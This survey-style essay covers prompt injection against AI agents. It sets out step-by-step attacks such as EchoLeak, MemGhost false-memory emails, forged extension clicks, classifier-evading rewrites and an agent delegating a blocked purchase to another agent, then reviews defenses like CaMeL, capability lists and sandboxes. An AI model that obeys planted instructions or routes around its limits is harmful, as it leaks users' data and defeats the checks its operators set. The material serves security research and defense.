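These results don't show that internal detectors withstand adaptive attacks. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of the attacks against the two models, but the attacker never received the detectors' scores. They also report only AUROCs, not detection rates at a low false-positive rate. Both work for Operant AI, a security company, though they weren't testing one of its products.

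Attention Tracker was less consistent in the PVDetector tests. With a Llama model, it missed at most 5.33% of attacks on the recipe agent, but with an older Qwen model it missed up to 27%. It also missed 79% of one type of attack on a simulated factory-monitoring agent that also used Llama. Internal detectors, like text classifiers, evidently need testing on the particular model and task.

### What a filter still does well

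Classifiers are good at stopping low-effort attacks that resemble known ones. In Liu's tests, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both intended for outside content that reaches agents, caught more than 70% of the injections on each agent benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate. At their default thresholds, they flagged less than 1% of the harmless outputs. Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer injections but also raised almost no false alarms. It takes about a twentieth of a second per text, so one GPU could check a million outputs in roughly 15 hours.

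These filters can remove many copied payloads before the agent reads them. This makes it more practical to use a slower judge, since it has fewer alarms to check. To get past the filter, an attacker has to change the payload, which can make it less effective on the agent.

Biswas measured whether injections still work after being rewritten to evade a classifier. A language model wrote four innocuous-sounding versions of each of 91 injections, and a program kept the one that the classifier scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt Guard and from 64.8% to 86.8% for Protect AI's classifier. But the softer wording also made the injections less effective on a small Qwen model. The originals had worked 38.5% of the time, while the versions selected against the two classifiers worked only 15.4% and 19.8% of the time.

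The rewritten attacks both passed the classifier and worked 15.4% of the time against Prompt Guard and 16.5% against Protect AI. In an earlier test of 210 injections on the same model, unaltered attacks succeeded 23% and 29% of the time, respectively. The two sets of attacks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but the attacker may well have done better by not rewriting anything. Rewriting reduced the success rate less for some attacks. Injections that made the model use emoji had always worked, and the versions rewritten to get past Protect AI's classifier still worked 76.9% of the time.

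The program made this mistake because it chose each version by the classifier's score alone. A search that also runs the agent, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, avoids the mistake but needs more attempts and a copy of the agent to test against.

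## What has happened to agents in real use?

Researchers have hijacked working agents from most of the large AI companies, often with a single email, web page or calendar invitation. People have also planted thousands of instructions for AI on the open web, though most are crude and many aren't malicious. We can't infer from either fact how many users have been harmed, because agents may not have obeyed the planted instructions, and users may not notice when an agent does.

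### EchoLeak: past the classifier and out through an image

Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, published EchoLeak in June 2025. It was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, files and chats. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and it is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked like this:

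1. The attacker sent an email worded as instructions to the employee who would receive it. It never mentioned Copilot or AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The email touched on many topics, so that some part of it would match a later question. When the employee asked Copilot about one of them, the search step fetched that part along with confidential material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential material into the web address of an image in its answer. A safeguard that removed outside links missed this one because of the format it was written in.
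4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved addresses, so the attacker sent the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list, which passed it on.

The classifier missed the attack because an ordinary instruction inside an ordinary document looks harmless, a mistake Biswas later measured. The classifier was only the first of several protections, and a working safeguard at step 3 or 4 would have stopped the data from leaking even after Copilot followed the email's instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

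### Four reports from July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, gathered four pieces of research published within about ten days in July and argued that they revealed the same flaw. The Hacker News (2026) covered the first, in which the company Manifold Security took control of Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome. In the second, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted false memories by email. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes the third, an experiment by the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear. The fourth, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, counts changes to the connectors that link a chatbot to other companies' apps.

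| Research | Product | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security | Claude for Chrome | The extension accepts a click forged by another extension | None by 14 July, though Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw, Claude Code SDK and other agents | The agent saves a stranger's claim as its own memory | No single patch, because the weakness is in how such agents work |
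| Paxton-Fear | An open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain | Ten poisoned training examples | No patch, and few reliable ways to detect the tampering |
| PromptArmor | Connectors for Claude and ChatGPT | Connectors gain new abilities after a company has approved them | No attack took place, so there was nothing to patch |

Only the memory attack depends on planting text for an agent to read. Manifold classes its finding as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker can't write any text. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Clicking a particular button on Anthropic's website starts a task, and the extension doesn't check whether a person or a program made the click, so another extension can forge it. The prompt that runs is Anthropic's own, so it contains no injected text for a filter to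 flag.

Anthropic added the nine-task limit in May as a fix for ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that let a rogue extension give Claude any prompt. Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News then unpacked the version current in July and found the flaw still there. By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but if the "Act without asking" setting is on, the task runs silently. An attacker would presumably still need a way to extract the information Claude read.

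In an experiment, Paxton-Fear retrained a model until it reliably wrote code that lets outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The retraining took about an hour and cost less than $100. Because the flaw is in the model rather than in planted text, someone who later uses it can supply clean documents and still get unsafe code.

PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors connector changes, found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June. Most of the changes were probably ordinary updates, but some affected text that the model reads. Connector makers rewrote 1,127 descriptions of when and how to use a tool, and 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's context. One connector tells the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and PromptArmor points out that the feedback could contain the user's data.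 Whoever controls a connector can therefore give the agent new instructions long after a company has reviewed the connector.

The four cases are less alike than Constantin's headline suggests. In all four, software or its users relied on something without checking where it came from or whether it had changed, but a better filter for planted text would have helped in only one.

### A false memory from one email

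The memory attack deserves more attention because Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker only one email and no feedback. Most adaptive attacks rely on feedback from the target, which a stranger who emails Maya doesn't get, so laboratory results may not carry over to real use.

Suppose the attacker wants Maya's agent to believe that she likes every summary to end with "marmalade". The attack succeeds only if three things happen:

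- the agent saves the false preference in its long-term memory;
- its reply to Maya doesn't reveal that it has done so;
- in a later session, the preference changes what the agent does.

The researchers built a local imitation of a personal agent and trained a language model to write emails that would plant a false memory in it. The model's score depended on whether the imitation saved the false memory and whether its reply revealed the attack. The trained model, called MemGhost, could write an email for a new target in one pass, without first testing it on the target's agent.

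They tested MemGhost on 56 cases it hadn't trained on, using a real mail server and inboxes that mixed one malicious email with harmless ones. All three conditions held in 87.5% of cases for OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4. The figure was 71.4% for an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack also worked with other agents and other kinds of memory, and against defences that screened the input, changed the model or restricted the system around it.

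So attackers can practice in private instead of relying on feedback from the victim, at least when they know roughly how the agent works. The test didn't involve anyone's actual mailbox, though, and Zhang and colleagues assume that users never look at the agent's memory or its record of tool calls. That is probably true of most people. Many personal agents also check mail on a schedule and contact the user only if something seems urgent, so users have even less to notice.

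### Browsers and coding agents

Zenity, the company behind the WhatsApp attack on Atlas, demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and extensions at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes a calendar invitation that took over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet in about five seconds. The attack worked because Comet could read and write local files, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed. Zenity also made the Claude extension send phishing emails and made Gemini in Chrome delete rented servers on Amazon's cloud.

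In another attack, Atlas wasn't allowed to click the final button to buy something on Amazon. According to SecurityWeek, it asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order instead. A limit on one agent evidently does little if that agent can ask another to do the same thing. The attack is hard to patch because it uses the browser's intended functions, reading pages and acting in the user's accounts.

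Gemini in Chrome resisted best. The researchers got it to open a malicious web address only by breaking the address into chunks and having Gemini reassemble them. This simple split attack worked on a live product, which the laboratory studies of fragments didn't test. We don't know whether a filter or the model had blocked the complete address, or whether the chunks came in separate items. Google patched every flaw Zenity reported. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't think they were worth fixing.

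Like Zenity, the security company LayerX had broken these products. In June, it tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

Coding agents face a similar risk because strangers can write to them. Anyone can propose a change to a public software project, and some projects have an agent read the proposal before a person does. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security tested for this risk on the public code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the configurations the companies ship by default.

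Anthropic's agent gave up secrets in two steps that each seemed reasonable. The software around the model approved a command because it looked safe, and later published the command's output by default. Anthropic patched what Meged reported and paid him, but he learned from each patch where the new limit was and found another way around it. His last attack made no connection to an outside server, wrote nothing and left no logs. Google's tool failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a task could leave files that the next stage treated as trusted.

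Meged sees prompt injection as only the way the attack was delivered in all these cases. He thinks the real faults were in how the surrounding software decided what to trust, and that someone watching only the prompts would miss them.

### What people plant on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied the injections people actually plant. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. They also added results from two services that scan machines connected to the internet. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

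Even for the best-known phrases, more than half of the matches were benign. In the web archive, confirmed injections appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

The injections are very repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. These are the six most common:

| What the text asks an AI to do | Instances | Hosts (sites or servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
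| Tell a story on some topic | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to a different website | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed string without end | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial on some topic | 998 | 12 |

Few of these would do a user much harm. Khodayari and colleagues count roughly 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 meant to expose bots and 1,500 meant to manipulate a reputation. An odd request such as the one for random numbers can expose a bot, because a person would never act on it. Only the last group, about a tenth of the total, is clearly meant to mislead, though some of the 7,000 or so injections outside these three groups may be too.

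The request for endless repetition appears on 1,018 hosts because somebody reused a template. The copies aren't colluding content in the sense used for fragments and corroborating documents, since the other copies don't make an agent that reads one more likely to obey it.

About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test whether the injections work, giving each model the pages in four formats. When they reduced a page to plain text, some smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. In formats that kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure still showed that the instruction came from an odd place. A developer who strips out the structure to save tokens may be removing information that helps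 models resist injections.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more worrying account in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), based on malicious sites in the company's own monitoring data. Unit 42 found pages that tried to make agents delete data, send payments, leak information or recommend a phishing site that posed as a betting company. It also identified 22 techniques for writing or hiding the payload, including invisible characters, several layers of encoding and payload splitting.

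The two studies' findings differ partly because the researchers looked in different places. Khodayari and colleagues searched a general archive, so they found hobbyists and publishers as well as criminals, while Unit 42's customers pay it to find threats. Unit 42 also rates an injection's severity by the attacker's intent, not the outcome. A page containing instructions to destroy a database counts as critical even if every agent ignores them.

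Unit 42's most detailed example, reported in December 2025, is an advertisement for "military glasses". The page has a fake discount, fake comments and a hidden message for any AI that reviews advertisements. The message claims to contain new system instructions, says a compliance team has already checked the advertisement, and repeats the word for approval many times. The repetition is crude, but the invented compliance check is the kind of context manipulation that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested.

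Unit 42's article opens with an instruction to AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A filter that looks for instructions to AI in web pages might well flag it.

### Attacks with victims

The researchers and companies have reported no victims of the demonstrations above outside the tests. Unit 42 also knew of no confirmed case in which hidden text had got a scam past a working advertisement checker. A survey of web pages is unlikely to find one, because it records only what someone planted, not what an agent did after reading it.

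One attack that reached ordinary users came directly from research. In February 2026, security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a flaw in how the makers of Cline, a coding agent, handled bug reports. An agent built on Claude Code read every new report and could run commands, so malicious instructions in a report's title could start a chain of steps that gave an attacker the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

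Eight days later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline's makers withdrew it. Khan said someone else had found his test of the method and used it against Cline.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have used the same access to deliver something much worse. The victims had only installed an update from a company whose agent had read the planted text, so no filter on their own agents could have protected them.

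### Why is planted text so much cruder than the attacks in papers?

Unit 42 notes that researchers have demonstrated severe attacks, but those found in practice before its own study were mostly opportunistic. One explanation is that attackers haven't yet needed anything better. Many people who plant text on their own sites want only to annoy a bot or promote themselves, and copying a known phrase takes almost no effort. Even a 1% success rate may be enough on a page that thousands of agents read. Refining an attack takes practice on a copy of the target, and a criminal who can still fool people with ordinary phishing has little reason to do that work.

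This explanation fits most of what Khodayari and colleagues found, since few of the texts were meant to steal anything. It fits people who want money less well, because their crude text would usually fail, at least on the models tested, which gives them a reason to improve it. The techniques Unit 42 lists suggest that some are trying to.

The other explanation is that better attacks exist but go unnoticed. This is worth taking seriously because Khodayari and colleagues could find only text that contained a known phrase. They report that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly, but they had searched for phrases that give such direct orders. An email with a forged permission and the three false pages about the bakery contain no such phrase.

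The surveys also covered only material that crawlers or scanners can reach. EchoLeak and the memory attack arrived by email, and Zenity used calendar invitations as well as emails and posts. A criminal after a particular company's data would probably choose a private channel too. Several of the attacks were also designed to leave no trace. If a filter misses an injection and the agent's reply looks normal, neither the company nor the user has anything to report.

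The fact that a search would have missed refined attacks doesn't show that they are common. Large thefts tend to come to light through missing money or misused accounts, even when nobody noticed the break-in. The Cline release was public and lasted only hours. An attacker quietly reading one person's mail could go unnoticed for much longer, so known cases probably over-represent attacks with visible results.

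For public web pages, the first explanation seems better supported. Most of the known text serves purposes that don't require skill, and the models tested usually ignored it. For email, calendars and shared files, the surveys provide almost no evidence either way. The Cline case suggests that the gap can close quickly, since someone used a published method within days once there was something to gain.

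A less biased survey would be difficult. Khodayari and colleagues considered using trained detectors, which don't depend on a list of phrases, but found them too expensive to run on a billion pages. A random sample of one million pages would be affordable, but at the rate they measured it would contain only about eight known injections, probably mixed with thousands of false alarms that someone would have to read. Companies that run agents are better placed to find injections, because they can start from actions users didn't want and trace them back to the text that caused them.

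## What protects an agent when a filter fails?

The most dependable defences limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. They don't have to recognise an attack, and most of them work just as well when the attacker has spread it over several documents. But they make agents less useful, and they can't stop an agent from repeating something false. The main alternative is to train the model to resist injections. This reduces the agent's usefulness much less, and the best models now resist most attacks, but there is no guarantee that they will resist the next one.

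### Training against an attacker that also learns

A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only that list. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, blame the small size of such lists, which lets a model overfit to the patterns they contain. One remedy is to train an attacker at the same time, so that the agent keeps meeting new attacks. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, did this in September with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B:

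1. Two stronger models attack the untrained agent, and the researchers train an attacking model to imitate the attempts that worked.
2. The agent works on a task while the attacker plants text in the tool output. If the agent ignores the first injection, the attacker can look at what the agent did and write a different one for the next tool output.
3. Separate checks record whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task.
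4. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models. In some rounds each faces an older version of its opponent, so that the agent stays able to resist earlier attacks.
5. The trained attackers then attack two stronger agents, and the original agent learns to imitate the runs in which these finished the task safely.

In step 4 the agent earns 1 point for finishing safely, loses 0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and loses 1 if the attack succeeds. Suppose an agent that carries on falls for the attack with probability *r* and otherwise finishes safely. Carrying on then earns (1 − *r*) − *r* = 1 − 2*r* points on average, which is better than the −0.2 for giving up whenever *r* is below 0.6. The agent therefore has little reason to give up just to stay safe.

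The researchers tested the result on 1,187 cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, against an attacker that revised its injections during each task.

| Version of the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed attacks only | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained alongside the attacker (steps 1–4) | 25.8% | 54.8% |
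| Full method (steps 1–5) | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the last step. The stronger agents that the model copied were already hard to attack (attacks on one of them, GLM-5.2, succeeded 0.4% of the time on the same cases), but a further comparison suggests that copying alone doesn't explain the result. When the stronger agents faced only fixed attacks in step 5, attacks on the finished model succeeded 9.0% of the time. When the researchers kept the trained attackers for step 5 but skipped the earlier training, the rate was 6.0%. With both the earlier training and the trained attackers, it was 0.25%.

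The rate rose to 4.97% when four trained attackers had two attempts each. On AgentLAB, where an unfamiliar attacker, GPT-5.4, wrote the attacks, 14.1% succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 15.8% before step 5. The 0.2% rate therefore seems to depend partly on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues built their attacker from the same base model as the agent, and acknowledge that a different attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed.

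A model trained to resist injections doesn't need a separate filter, but it still has to recognise an injection well enough to ignore it. Whether it can recognise an instruction split into fragments probably depends on which attacks it faced in training. CoER's attacker can plant text at several points in a task, so it could in principle learn to split instructions this way. However, the paper mostly describes the attacker revising failed attempts, and the main tests don't measure split instructions separately.

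### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI runs a similar loop on a much larger scale. Its attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow type of attack, so Wallace and colleagues gave it a varied group of defenders. The practice settings include email, web search, coding and screenshots like those OpenAI's browser agent, Atlas, works from. In a screenshot, GPT-Red might control only an advertisement or a comment box.

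GPT-Red learned to write text that resembles the target model's own reasoning, which the target then continues as if it had generated it. Ye and colleagues found the same technique independently. In tests that delivered these attacks in a chat message, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's output, resisted 95.9%.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red write new injections for scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, and fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average rates from the model's system card (its safety report), as updated on 3 August 2026. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol (the most capable version), 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct injections succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts on Sol.

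Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 compares several companies' models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its table, as relayed by the security technologist Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
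| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

The 20.0% for Sol doesn't contradict OpenAI's 3.77%, which is a rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker making fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. The trends are harder to reconcile, because OpenAI reports steady gains up to GPT-5.6 while Gray Swan's benchmark shows almost none between GPT-5.5 and Sol. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and also graded it with GPT-Red, so the model may have improved more against that attacker than against others. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people wrote for the competition when OpenAI reran them, but a static test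 set is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. Anthropic has an interest too, since it chose to publish a comparison in which its own model did best.

Results also vary with the setting and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3% (95% confidence). According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, an attack succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

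Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) says that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, presumably in situations those tests don't cover.

None of these tests covers instructions split across several emails, and OpenAI's training may not cover them well either. In each training exercise, GPT-Red could alter either a single tool output or a set of ordinary files. Lee and colleagues had few successes against GPT-5.6-Luna, and most of those used split instructions, which is consistent with the model having been trained mainly on attacks contained in one place.

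### Fixing the plan before reading the data

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has converged on enforcing security outside the model instead of training the model to refuse. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) argues that a detector has to catch every present and future way of hiding a payload, whereas if a system limits what untrusted text can do, a payload can get through and "it still cannot drive a critical action."

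CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Aktagon's summary, *CaMeL* (2026), describes it as a protective layer around a language model and says the model itself doesn't need to change. CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work without ever reading outside content, and a second model reads that content but has no tools.

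Suppose Maya asks her agent to summarise today's 20 emails and save the summary as a note. The attacker wants a calendar entry called "marmalade". A newsletter gives "marmalade" as its word of the week, and a style note from another address says that every summary gets a calendar entry named after the word of the week. An ordinary agent that connects the two emails might well create the entry. In a system like CaMeL, the attack goes as follows:

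1. The planning model reads Maya's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches today's emails, has the reading model summarise them, and saves the result as a note.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels each one with its source.
3. The reading model receives all 20 emails. It may connect the fragments and conclude that Maya needs a calendar entry, but it can only return text.
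4. The interpreter labels that text as coming from all 20 emails and handles it as a value to store, never as a command.
5. Before saving the note, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's policy, which allows outside text in a private note. The program then ends.

The attack stops at step 3 because the compromised model has no calendar tool and the plan contains no calendar step. This defense doesn't depend on detecting that the two emails were connected.

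The labels matter when a tool call needs a detail from the emails. Suppose Maya asks the agent to send her sandwich order to whoever is organising Friday's lunch. An attacker could use one email to say that the organiser has changed and another to give the new organiser's address. If the program works out a value *v* from inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the interpreter gives it all of their sources:

sources(*v*) = sources(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*x*ₙ).

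The address therefore carries the labels of both emails. A policy that accepts only recipients from Maya or her contacts will block the message or ask her about it. Splitting an attack across more emails can only add sources to the list, so it never makes a value look more trustworthy. The interpreter makes one check per tool call, while a filter looking for fragments among 20 emails has more than a million combinations to check.

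This protection depends on correct labels. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that an instruction may also arrive through a source the system's policy treats as trusted, such as a colleague whose account an attacker has taken over. Labels have to stay attached to anything the agent stores, or weeks later the agent could mistake a stranger's claim for one of its own notes.

### Where a fixed plan falls short

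CaMeL wouldn't stop the original "marmalade" attack, because the plan is to summarize the emails and the stray word arrives as part of the summary. It also wouldn't protect against the three false pages about the bakery, since the plan was to look up the closing day. Maya could use the labels to see which websites the answer came from, but not whether it was true. Having the model answer from each passage separately helps only while planted passages are in the minority.

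Fixed plans also fail when the next step depends on what the agent reads. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks for a code it has just sent to the user's inbox. The request is an instruction in tool output, and the agent has to follow it to finish the job. An agent repairing software has this problem at almost every step, since it must run the program, read the error and decide what to try next. If Maya asks her agent to do whatever Tom's email says, the planning model can't write a useful plan without reading it.

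In one set of tests about leaking secrets, *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that splitting the agent into a planner and a reader reduced the attack success rate to 0% at 90% utility, a measure of how much legitimate work still gets done. That loss of utility is modest, but it would probably be larger on long tasks that change direction.

Some designs keep the checks on values and drop the fixed plan. *ROPE* (2026) starts from a list of tools that change something, such as a payment tool, and marks the details an attacker would want to choose, such as the recipient. For each task, it uses rules that limit where each of those details may come from. The agent can call tools in any order, but a payment goes through only if its recipient came from an accepted source. Such a rule would protect Maya's sandwich order while still letting her agent react to an email.

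### Twin Agent: letting a short hint through

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, proposed another compromise in July. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't perform important actions. A Safe Agent performs them but never sees the untrusted text. At each step the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. The Safe Agent's action is then

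*A* = *π*(*T*, *H*, *I*), with the length of *H* at most *b*,

where *π* is the model's way of choosing an action, *T* is the trusted information, *H* the hint, *I* the history of its own actions, and *b* the limit that the developer sets. Because the Explore Agent already knows the Safe Agent's history, it needn't summarise everything it has read. It only has to supply what is missing for the next step, so a long repair job can change direction as often as necessary.

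Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption, which Hu and colleagues state openly, that short injections rarely work on the strongest models. In their experience, attacks that succeed against those models tend to be long. The system cuts off or blocks any hint over the length limit. It also runs an ordinary injection detector on each hint, so it still relies partly on recognizing attacks. Hu and colleagues report that Twin Agent prevented the injections and kept most of its usefulness in tests on software repair and on AgentDojo.

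A split attack makes that assumption less safe. The Explore Agent reads both emails to Maya and may combine them. The filler and the reconstruction cue won't fit in the hint, which should help, but "create a calendar entry called marmalade" fits easily. The Safe Agent then has to judge a short, plain suggestion from a channel it normally follows. A strong model may well ignore the suggestion if it has nothing to do with the task, but the length limit offers little protection if it looks like a sensible next step.

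Designers also need to choose carefully which text to treat as trusted. In the software repair tests, the Safe Agent can't read the bug report, because strangers can write bug reports, but it can read the project's files and the output of its own commands. An attacker who gets text into a project file would bypass the hints.

### Taking abilities away

Another way to contain an attack is to give the agent only the abilities a task needs. *Capabilities* are permissions that the software around the model holds and checks, such as permission to create a note with a certain title. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes such a system for coding agents. Ordinary code checks a proposed list of capabilities and locks it before the agent reads any file or tool output, then compares every tool call with the list. Planted text can change what the agent requests, but it can't add to the list. If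 the agent starts a helper agent, the helper receives only capabilities the list already covers.

In Maya's case, the list would contain reading email and creating a note, so the calendar attack would fail at the tool call no matter what the agent had concluded from the two emails. Unlike CaMeL, this system lets the agent read the emails and change its approach as it goes, so an attacker can still misuse any action on the list.

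The list can also include abilities that are dangerous only in combination. *The Framing Gap* names three conditions for a data leak: private information in the context, untrusted text, and a tool that can act on the outside world. An agent that may read Maya's calendar, read her email and open web pages meets all three. A stranger's email could lead it to put her appointments into a web address, as the attack on Grok did with a user's conversation.

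A developer can prevent this by withdrawing one ability as soon as the agent has the others. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a rule under which reading an email revokes the agent's tool for fetching web pages. The rule depends only on whether outside text has entered the context, so it works the same whether an instruction arrives in one email or in ten pieces. The paper defines what such a rule guarantees by comparing the real agent with a simpler reference agent. Each run of the real agent must have a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, actions and observations, so an injection can't achieve anything the reference agent would not also allow. The rule would also stop Maya's agent from opening a link a friend had emailed her, even if she wanted it to. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, propose a more gradual version in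 which an agent's capabilities can only shrink as it chains tools together.

Removing a tool from an agent doesn't always remove the ability it provided. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined the tools of one coding agent, grouped by what they could affect. For each type of effect, the test removed every tool that declared it, leaving only the shell, which runs general commands. The agent could still produce half of the types of effect some other way. One of the tools started another agent with the same tools, so blocking an action for the first agent didn't prevent it. Zenity's researchers exploited the same weakness when they had Atlas buy something through Amazon's assistant. A developer therefore has to work out everything the agent can reach through any chain of tools, and do so again whenever a tool changes. PromptArmor's count of changing connectors suggests how often that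 would be.

### Limiting the damage

A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after taking over the agent. *Kairos* (2026) puts the model, its tools, its memory and every program it starts inside one isolated area, with a few guarded channels to the outside. Every effect has to pass through a monitor and stays reversible until the monitor releases it. The design allows for the possibility that the agent may be fully hostile, so its protection doesn't depend on how many documents the attacker used. The monitor receives the effects in sequence, whether they came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote, which should help with information that leaves in small pieces. However, the sandbox guarantees only that effects are checked before release, so the agent's operators still need to give the monitor good rules.

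The simplest rule for outgoing traffic is a list of approved destinations. In *The Framing Gap*, such a list reduced leaks to 0% by design, because no wording or encoding can add an address to it. It also blocked legitimate messages to other addresses. The list doesn't control what happens to data after it reaches an approved destination, which is how EchoLeak got data past such a list.

Sometimes an attacker can read what the agent sends to an approved destination. Suppose Maya's agent is allowed to post to her company's public forum. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a monitor ignores the content and amount of what the agent sends, some run of the agent can, with the monitor's approval, send any secret through a permitted channel that outsiders can observe. Preventing this requires checking the content or the amount, which brings back the difficulties that filters have. But the check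 only has to cover what the agent posts to the forum, which is far less text than it reads.

Developers often ask the user to approve the remaining risky actions. *The Devil is in the Context* notes that a confirmation request works only if it shows the user what she needs to know. She also has to read it. Suppose Maya's agent asks for approval 40 times a day, or about 10,000 times in a working year, and one of those requests comes from an attack. On average, she will have approved about 5,000 harmless requests before the bad one arrives, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. An attacker can make this worse by flooding the user with approval requests, as the strongest attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* does with complete control of the model.

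Approval requests work better when they are rare and about things the user can judge. A request to send a sandwich order to an address that Maya has never written to is easier to assess than a request to run a long command. Similarly, the design in *Authority Is Not a String* asks the user only when a task needs something outside the original list, and then about one capability at a time.

### What would count as solved?

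In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, because language models have no boundary between instructions and data. He calls the models inherently confusable deputies. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. He therefore advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to avoid using a language model where the remaining risk would be unacceptable. OpenAI said in the same month that the problem may never be completely solved, according to The Decoder, and Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

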